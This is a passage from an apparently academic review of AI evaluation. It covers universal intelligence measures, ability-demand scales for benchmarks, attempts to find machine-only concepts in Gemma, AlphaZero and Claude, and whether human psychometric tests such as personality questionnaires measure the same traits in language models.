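A second technical problem is that nobody can calculate K in general. Showing that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to determine whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output. Legg and Hutter accept that this makes their measure impossible to apply directly. They suggest replacing K with a measure such as Leonid Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. This makes the theory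 somewhat less elegant but allows tests that someone could run.

### Does a scope have to be neutral?

Chollet objects to universal measures because he thinks no scope of tasks is neutral. Legg and Hutter call their measure unbiased because it favours simple environments, whatever those environments are about. They can answer the No Free Lunch theorem because they deliberately weight problems unequally. But Chollet seems right that choosing those weights is a way of choosing a scope, especially since which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine.

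A universalist can give up neutrality and still reject Chollet's conclusion, because a scope can be biased without being centred on humans. Someone has to choose the reference machine, but they could choose one because it has few internal states, a criterion that doesn't depend on what people find easy. Chollet would then have to rely on his practical argument for human-relevant tasks, which doesn't refute the universalist's definition.

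Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, suggest dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality, meaning how well and how reliably a system performs across many tasks. They want to know how success declines as tasks get harder, because a system that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. This avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but evaluators must still choose which tasks to include, since the average needs a distribution of tasks and the researchers ask for a "diverse and representative sample" without settling what it should represent.

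Their evidence also involves people. One of their complaints about ARC is that a model with a higher ARC score isn't necessarily better on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. That is a reasonable complaint about a test for choosing a product, but a universalist would not expect intelligence to match popularity with human users.

### One task, many interfaces

José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues have spent more than two decades trying to turn the universal view into usable tests. They call their field universal psychometrics, which means measuring cognitive abilities in any kind of subject. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) explains the field's main idea with the case of Kate Allatt, whose doctors thought she was in a vegetative state until people realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Her mind had been working, but nobody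 had found a way to communicate with her.

A universal test keeps the task the same and changes the interface, which is how the subject perceives the task and responds. A fair interface must not reveal part of the solution or hide information the subject needs. If testers don't know what suits a subject, they have to try different interfaces and speeds and count the best result. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that a universal test has to adapt to each subject.

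They reject standard IQ tests for this purpose. In 2003, Dowe and a colleague wrote a small program that scored fairly well on many of them, though nobody would call it intelligent. Hernández-Orallo's own C-test asks for the next item in a series, as part of an IQ test might, but he calculated the difficulty of each series with Levin's Kt. IQ testers usually estimate difficulty from how many people get a question wrong. Kt gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on human results, at least for this narrow kind of problem.

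The group then designed a broader test, in which a subject interacts with environments that become more complex and faster as it succeeds. Testers can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a more accurate result. Researchers tried a simplified prototype on people and on some classic learning algorithms, using the same exercises with different interfaces. The people did not clearly outperform the algorithms.

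Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype didn't measure intelligence properly. They had reasons besides the result, including that the patterns were too simple, the prototype didn't adapt to the subject and it involved no social behaviour. Still, they knew something was wrong because they were already confident that people are more intelligent than those algorithms. A surprising result on a universal test could mean that the test is flawed or that we are wrong about our own intelligence. Testers who always assume the test is flawed are using people to check it, even if its definition includes no human score.

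### Rating what a task demands

A more practical approach is to describe the tasks in detail. An average score is a poor guide to how a system will do on any particular question. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but someone using only that average would predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem and the hardest. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), including Hernández-Orallo, rate how much each question demands of different abilities and compare those demands with what a system can do. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint. The journal version (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* under the same title.

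They use 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. A question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require better arithmetic. Each scale has a written guide that describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for each level. A question about where Sally will look for her marble, after Anne moved it while Sally was out of the room, might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

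OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The ratings suggest that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other abilities. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the same scales to choose smaller sets of test questions that cost less to run.

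Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on one scale using only the questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. They calculate the share that the system answers correctly at each level and fit a curve that falls as the level rises. The system's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, with an average of 62% on the questions used. Adding more level-5 questions could lower that average to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. It would also stay the same if other models joined the study, which is an advantage over factor analysis, the technique behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of human abilities. Factor analysis can find different abilities when the set of models changes.

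The 18 abilities together form a profile. If a system's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is below what the question demands.

To make more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor on each model's results, using the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these predictors with two others that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings. They measured how often a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The table gives averages over 15 models, with more weight given to more accurate models.

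| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Simple numerical summary of the question text | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings made little difference on familiar tasks, where a language model could learn the patterns without them. They helped more on new benchmarks, which matters because people often want to use a system for untested tasks. But predictions for reasoning models became much worse on these benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so that shortage is probably a bigger problem for current ones.

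### Where people come back in

The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that a moderate number of basic abilities may be common to humans, animals and machines. The ADELE study doesn't test this universalist idea, because all 15 subjects were language models.

The list of abilities is partly human in origin. It draws on human psychology as well as research on animals and AI. The researchers also wanted abilities that people would find meaningful. But they left out some that they thought would reveal little about machines, including working memory and processing speed, which are both on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

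The levels refer to people more than the list does. Zhou and colleagues call their scales absolute because a model's measured ability doesn't depend on other models. But as a rule of thumb, they base the levels on how many people could answer a question. Roughly one person in 100 could answer a level-3 question, and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. For knowledge, the levels run from about elementary school to graduate study. The researchers used this rule as a guideline for writing the scales, and didn't give all 16,108 questions to people to check it.

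Difficulty levels based on how many people could answer a question are hard to use for measuring systems that surpass people. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend their scales beyond 5 with a second guide that runs to 10 and above. By their rule, about one person in a billion, or about eight people alive today, could answer a level-10 question. Nobody could find and test those people, so the higher levels would need some other basis, perhaps the time or computation that a problem requires.

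Five of the paper's authors also checked GPT-4o's ratings by rating samples of questions themselves, discussing their larger disagreements and comparing the results. The average agreement was 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Independent raters would have provided better evidence, although Zhou and colleagues don't treat human ratings as the correct answer and also judge the scales by how well they predict. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the models under test, and it was the easiest model to predict. Its double role probably doesn't explain this, because it was also the easiest for the two predictors that used no ratings.

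In theory, a measure of intelligence can avoid using people as the standard. Legg and Hutter's formula would apply in a universe without humans, though someone would still have to choose a reference machine before using it to rank anything. In practice, researchers have come close to such a measure only on narrow problems such as the C-test's series, where they can calculate difficulty directly. For broad abilities, they still depend on people to choose what to measure, set the levels and notice when a result looks absurd.

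Broad scales can still be useful for machines, just as the foot, which began as a measure of the human body, works for planks. But carpenters already know that planks have length, while we may not know all the abilities a machine has. Zhou and colleagues' scales can only measure abilities that someone has thought to write a guide for, so an ability that people lack would appear in the results, if at all, as successes that the scales fail to predict.

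## Whether machines have concepts that people lack

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game and the match. People have studied Go for a very long time, so the move raised the possibility that the program had learned something about the game that no person had.

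Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind move 37, a pattern it would also recognise in other positions, and that people have yet to work out what it was. But Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, point out that a machine can become superhuman through computing power, through new ways of reasoning with what people already know, or through knowledge that people lack. If AlphaGo looked further ahead than Lee, it might have found the move using a familiar idea of what makes a good position. To show that a machine has a concept people lack, researchers need to find something that guides its choices in many situations and show that people didn't already have it.

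### Why an old word might mislead

Hewitt and colleagues picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles, a diagram that Kim introduced in 2022. People and machines share the concepts in the overlap. Outside it are concepts that only people have and concepts that only machines have, the latter perhaps including whatever led to move 37. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the overlap is smaller than it looks, because concepts that seem the same would turn out to differ on close examination.

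They use "concept" broadly, to include ways of grouping things, ways of judging them, and skills. Some researchers would want a stricter definition. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may point to something essential in what people mean by "concept". If so, the machine-only part of the diagram might contain useful patterns that aren't really concepts. The broad definition is still adequate for asking whether a model relies on distinctions that people don't make.

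In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a passage was positive or negative. It became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this is a reasonable first label, but that it encourages confirmation bias. Given the familiar name, researchers expect the unit to respond to sentiment as a person would, and may not look for cases where it doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call it something like "sentiment-M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that nobody yet knows where it differs from the human concept.

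The new label is a sensible precaution, but it can bias researchers toward assuming that the unit differs from the human concept, just as "sentiment" can bias them toward assuming that it is the same. Hewitt and colleagues state as a premise that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, so their paper isn't evidence for that claim. Either label is a guess about how the unit will behave on new text, and researchers can test it on sarcasm, mixed reviews and other cases where the two guesses disagree.

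Hewitt and colleagues' other argument for new words is about detail. A complete record of a network's calculations is exact, but nobody can understand the network by reading it. A remark such as "AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position" is easy to understand but too vague to predict a particular move. They argue that the words that survive in a language tend to fall between these extremes, because people stop using words that are too specific to apply often or too general to be informative.

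### Adding a word to a frozen model

Developers usually change how a model behaves by retraining it, which alters many of its internal numbers. Hewitt and colleagues instead add one word and leave all of those numbers unchanged.

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers first add a new token, with a starting embedding that is either random or copied from an existing word. They then write prompts that use the new word in ordinary English sentences, and pair each prompt with two responses, one that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. They train only the new embedding, so that the model comes to favour the first response over the second. Anyone can then use the word in a prompt, and the model behaves exactly as it did before on prompts without it.

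Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma model with three words, the first of which was for length. When they asked Gemma for a response of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, it never met the requirement on their test prompts. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on responses of the right length, many more responses met it.

The second word was for variety. Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of finding the number within ten guesses. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even with 100 guesses its chance was about 20%. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and it needed far fewer of them.

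Unlike these two words, which convey human concepts to the machine, the third was meant to convey one of the machine's concepts to people. The researchers had Gemma write several responses to each request and score them, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The word should therefore mean "good" by Gemma's standard. When they used it to ask for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was "extremely not good", Gemma responded that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Refusals had often been among the responses it scored lowest. Over 50 samples of each kind, Gemma gave its "extremely good" responses an average of 3.8 out of 5 and its "extremely not good" ones 3.2.

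The refusal is interesting because the researchers hadn't trained the word in the phrase "not good", and a person asked for a bad tiramisu recipe would probably leave out the coffee rather than warn about hazardous ingredients. But it is weak evidence for a concept that only machines have. The difference in scores is small, and ordinary English can describe what the experiment revealed about Gemma's standard, which is that it scores refusals low and effusive writing high.

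### Asking a model to define its new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly. They trained a newer Gemma model on words for seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples. On average, the words moved the model 92% of the way, but the word for long answers moved it only 36%.

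They also asked Gemma what its new words meant. Nobody had trained it on definitions, but it described the word for wrong answers as involving "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". A model can easily make up a definition, so the researchers put each definition into the prompt in place of the new word and checked whether it had the same effect. A stronger model compiled Gemma's answers to a questionnaire into long descriptions, and these covered 83% of the distance on average. Gemma's first one-word synonym covered only 25%.

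Some of the synonyms made little sense to the researchers. Gemma's suggested synonyms for a word trained on single-sentence answers included "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

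The "lack" example is the most direct sign in this work that models use words differently from people, but it came from an informal experiment, and the researchers didn't test how people interpret the word. Someone asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing, and write less. The example would be more convincing if people had tried and failed to guess what the word did to the models.

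The 83% figure matters more for the argument about vocabulary, because it shows that a long description in existing words can work nearly as well as a new word. But people chose all seven concepts and already had words for them, so it is unsurprising that English could describe them.

A harder case was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can state this concept in a sentence but would have little idea how to write such an answer. With the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. For short answers and answers with many numbers, the examples worked at least as well as the new words. This suggests that new words may be most useful where people lack a ready description, though the researchers compared the word only with examples and not with the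 best description anyone could write.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a better place to look for machine-only concepts, because programs have played better than people for decades and people have a large vocabulary for describing the game. Schut and colleagues, again including Kim, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. For each position it is given, AlphaZero's neural network identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses this output to explore how the game might continue.

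Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass to another player to help solve a task. They assume each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. For any position, this activity is a long list of numbers, z. The concept's direction is another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results, written v · z, gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

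To find concepts that nobody has named, they compare the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse continuations that it considered. Whatever led it to prefer the first should be more strongly present there. They therefore look for the list v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ is the network's activity along the chosen continuation, and z⁻ is its activity along a rejected one. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small pushes most of those numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

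The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so these positions should involve things the program learned late in training. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, and would be expected to take about 61% of the points in a match against the weaker one.

The researchers first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports the results for the network layer they studied most. The inequality held for 99% of new examples when the concept was which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

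### Which concepts were useful and new?

The search produced many candidates, most of which were useless or familiar. Schut and colleagues first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

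They then tested for novelty by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and as many from human games, through AlphaZero's network. They used the activity from each set of games to reconstruct each concept's list of numbers, and kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts. AlphaZero's games also produced more varied activity than human games did, with 8,269 independent directions in one late layer compared with 7,857, though the positions themselves were about equally varied.

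The novelty test measures how AlphaZero's network represents human games, which may differ from what the players were thinking. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely play it, perhaps because it takes too long to work out in a timed game. The test could count such an idea as new.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The final test was on four chess players, named in the preprint as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each player tried about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers didn't describe the concepts or say which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

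| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| **All** | **13 of 52** | **24 of 51** | **22** |

The gains here are calculated from the counts, because the published table gives the fourth grandmaster a gain of 6 points, which doesn't match the numbers beside it. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since results this mixed imply at least 0.3, but even at 0.3, chance would be a fairly unlikely explanation for the gain.

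In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then planned to retreat it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen, the most powerful piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without the detour, the same sacrifice would lose the game. After seeing AlphaZero's moves, the grandmaster called the detour "clever". In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn away from its own king, which the grandmaster described as "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

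The gains are encouraging, but we can't tell from them what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted them to look for strange and complicated moves. When the student was a program, the researchers could compare lessons on the concept with lessons on random positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Kramnik had also co-written an earlier study of AlphaZero's chess, so at least one of the four already knew the program well. Schut and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, which seems right. Hewitt and colleagues are less careful when they cite the study as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable".

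It is also unclear whether these concepts are new or are familiar ones weighted differently. The preprint suggests that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the value of the pieces, and more to space and piece activity. AlphaZero also has no reason to finish a game quickly, and it doesn't try to confuse its opponent, as people sometimes do, because it learned by playing against itself. A grandmaster who learned to worry less about losing pieces would have changed a habit, and could explain the change in words that every chess player knows. Schut and colleagues count new connections between known concepts as superhuman knowledge, which is reasonable for their purposes. But anyone who uses the study to argue that existing words are inadequate needs examples of concepts that those words can't easily express.

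### The case for convergence

Some researchers expect that better models will divide up the world much as people do. The best-known source of this idea is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge, because they are all modelling the same world. To compare two networks, they checked which items each one represents as similar. If a vision model represents photographs of a lake and a river as close together, for example, a language model might do the same with the captions. More capable language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement was still low, at about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

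Networks could also agree with one another but differ from people. The word "lack" may be an example, since it made two models give shorter answers and puzzled the researchers. Comparing models directly with people avoids this problem. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues repeatedly gave models three objects and asked which was the odd one out, a task that psychologists use to study how people group things. From 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that predicted the models' judgements. The researchers could interpret the dimensions, and they concluded that the models' object concepts were similar to people's but not identical.

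This is good evidence of overlap in everyday concepts, but it doesn't show why the overlap exists. Models learn from text in which people describe such objects, so they could reproduce human groupings without having converged on the structure of the world. People also had to interpret the dimensions, and Hewitt and colleagues would expect confirmation bias in that step.

AlphaZero is a cleaner case because it learned without human data and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) were still able to predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its network. The structure of chess seems to have led people and the program to some of the same ideas.

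So AlphaZero provides evidence for both sides. It can share many concepts with people and still have others that they lack. Hewitt and colleagues reply similarly to the convergence argument. They accept that people and machines have come to share more concepts as models have learned to write coherent text, but they expect the gap to widen again once machines can do things that people can't. They also point out that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response.

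They infer too quickly that machines with superhuman abilities have concepts that people lack. A calculator multiplies faster than any person without using a concept that people lack. Superhuman ability makes it more plausible that a machine has new concepts, but researchers still have to find them, as Schut and colleagues tried to do.

### A structure borrowed from neuroscience

Machines might also resemble people in how they organise their concepts, whatever those concepts are. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read. People can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace can hold only a little at a time.

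Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction of activity in the middle of the network that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general readiness to say a word from its use in one context. Comparing the model's current activity with these directions gives a list of words the model is disposed to say. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a table of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another.

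When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered "rugby". They also told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", although the model wrote neither.

Gurnee and colleagues then split the model's activity for a concept into the part that the lens picks up and everything else. The first part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variation in that activity. But swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the rest. When they suppressed the first part, the model could still write fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. They take no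 position on whether the model has subjective experiences.

The study is evidence for using human cognition as a reference point, since a theory of the human brain helped researchers find a structure that they could then test by intervening in the model. They say the match is incomplete. The theory describes signals that loop between brain regions, whereas the sharing they observed happens in a single pass through the network's layers. The model also has no obviously separate input processors. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, questioned Anthropic's researchers before the report was finished. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their queries. Their involvement probably improved the report, but it also makes their published commentary less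 independent than a review by people who had no part in the work.

The study can't settle whether the model has concepts that people lack. In its basic form, the lens shows only single tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it would either miss an unfamiliar concept or show it as the closest familiar words. The lens also misses at least 90% of the variation in the model's activity. That remainder could include machine-only concepts, but much of it could be routine work such as tracking parts of speech.

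Hewitt and colleagues could also argue that people who looked for words were bound to find them. The interventions are a partial answer, because swapping in the rugby direction changed the model's output. But they don't show that the model's concept of rugby covers exactly what people mean by the word.

### What would settle the disagreement

Even if machines have unfamiliar concepts, existing words may be enough to describe them at length. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues largely concede that people may be able to describe any concept in ordinary language, but they object that the descriptions would be long and awkward. A short word like "house" saves people from describing a house every time they mention one, and it can combine with other words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin new words, as scientists often do. But it doesn't support the claim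 in the paper's title, because someone who needs a whole paragraph to explain a concept can still understand it.

The chess study also raises the possibility that people can learn a concept from examples before anyone can describe it well. Schut and colleagues say that their explanations may not fully capture what AlphaZero was doing. If the grandmasters did learn its concepts, they learned them without new words or good descriptions, though they would soon want words for them if they tried to discuss them.

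An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would extract a concept from a system that clearly surpasses people in some field, and recruit experts in that field. Some of the experts would study the best description of the concept anyone could write, however long. Others would study examples of the concept, and a comparison group would study equally strange examples of unrelated concepts. Everyone would then try to predict the system's choices in new situations.

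If experts learned the concept as well from the description as from the examples, existing words would be enough for it. If only the examples worked, the experts would have learned something nobody could yet put into words, and there would be a strong case for naming it. If neither group did better than the comparison group, the concept might be beyond those experts, or it might never have been a single concept. Training another program on the same examples would help to tell which, because if it learned from them, that would show they had something useful in common.

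To address the disagreement about convergence, researchers need a different measurement. They could track how well human concepts predict a system's choices as it improves from beginner to expert and then surpasses the best people, starting with saved versions of AlphaZero from different stages of its training. If the predictions kept getting better, that would support convergence. If they improved and then got worse, Hewitt and colleagues would have the evidence their premise currently lacks, and human concepts would be most useful for understanding systems about as capable as people.

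## Whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines

Researchers often describe machines in terms of traits that psychologists defined for people, and measure those traits with psychologists' tests. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on academic and professional exams with the spread of human scores. Other researchers have given language models IQ tests and personality questionnaires. A model that answers the questions will always get a score, as the calculator did on the digit-span test, but the score is informative about a trait only if the test also measures that trait in machines.

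### How psychologists build a test

The Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire for English-speaking adults, is based on a construct model, a theory of what the questionnaire is meant to measure. The theory describes personality with five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) and open-mindedness. For each trait, psychologists write statements, called items, that people with more of the trait should agree with more strongly. One item for open-mindedness asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find "clever ways to do things".

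Psychologists then calibrate the items on a sample of the people the test is for. They use factor analysis, the technique behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list of abilities, to check that answers to items for the same trait rise and fall together. They replace items that don't fit and try again, and they usually check the final selection on people whose answers they didn't use to choose it. They also need to validate the test by checking that scores relate to other things as the theory predicts. For example, people diagnosed with depression should tend to score high on neuroticism.

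A simple model connects each answer to the trait:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose trait level is zero, which psychologists usually set as the average. The loading is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. The noise covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread question. If an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5, someone two units above average should answer about 4. If the loading were zero, everyone's expected answer would be 3, and the item would not measure the trait.

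### Why the calibration may not transfer

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that these numbers apply only to the population in which psychologists estimated them. Nobody would use the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to assess young children, and a language model is much further from the intended population. The test items might relate differently to the trait in models, or the trait might not exist in them at all. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

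Psychologists have a condition for comparing groups fairly, called measurement invariance. People and machines with the same trait level should have the same distribution of answers. In symbols,

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the trait and g for a group, such as language models. The left side is the distribution of answers among members of that group with trait level y, and the right side is the distribution among everyone with trait level y. The two sides can be equal even if the groups differ in how much of the trait they have. But if models agreed with an item less often than equally extraverted people did, the test would make the models look less extraverted than they were.

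Researchers can't observe trait levels, so they estimate the intercepts, loadings and noise separately in each group and compare them. A weaker form of invariance requires only the loadings to match. If even that fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in the two groups.

Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with the "inventive" item. They gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times and treated the results as if they came from 100 people. They then compared the loadings with published ones from 470 people.

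| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A squared loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to this item but only about 6% in GPT-4's. In GPT-4, the item is almost as closely related to neuroticism as to the trait it is supposed to measure.

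This comparison has a serious weakness because the 470 people differ from one another, while the 100 sets of answers from GPT-4 differ mainly because the program picks tokens at random. If a psychologist gave one person the questionnaire on 100 days, much of the variation would come from mood, and the loadings might not match the published ones either. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, and report that other set-ups, such as asking the model to play different personas, didn't produce invariance either. The example is a good reason not to assume that the human calibration holds for GPT-4, but a study of many models could find a different pattern.

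A more direct check is whether the scores predict what models do. In a 2026 study cited by Sühr and colleagues, Jung and colleagues compared how models ranked on tests for sexism, racism and morality with how they ranked on practical tasks. They concluded that the tests don't transfer to models.

Even a test with clear right answers can give odd results when chatbots take it. Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, gave two chatbots a vocabulary test three times. Both did better than about 95% of people, and better than native speakers with doctorates. But they changed their answers between sessions on 42% of the questions they received more than once. They also sometimes invented answers that weren't among the options, even for questions they got right in other sessions. A person who gets a vocabulary question wrong most likely doesn't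 know the word, but a wrong answer from these chatbots was much weaker evidence of that.

### How a meaningless average can look human

Some researchers have compared a model's average personality scores with those of people and concluded that the model has a human-like personality. This is a mistake, because a model can get a moderate score just by agreeing with every item. Questionnaires often pair an item such as "I am outgoing" with a reverse-scored one such as "I am quiet", so that people who agree with everything don't seem extremely extraverted. If a model answers 4 to both on a scale from 1 to 5, the first answer counts as 4 and the second as 6 − 4 = 2, so the average is 3.

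In one reference sample of people, the average scores for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The model's average of 3 therefore looks like a typical adult's, although the model has claimed to be both outgoing and quiet. It would also have averaged 3 by answering 5 to both items, or 1 to both. In an earlier study, Sühr and several of the same colleagues found models trained to follow instructions repeating answers in this way.

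The contradiction is visible in the pairs of answers but not in the averages. Sühr and colleagues borrow a standard from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers to put their theories in "grave danger" of failing. Comparing averages doesn't do this, because researchers could have explained scores far from the human ones by saying that the model had a different personality.

### Passing an exam without understanding the subject

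Exams for people also depend on an assumption about how people misunderstand concepts. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can test understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of structured ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a teacher will soon notice.

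In their framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that classifies every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions for which this is true:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

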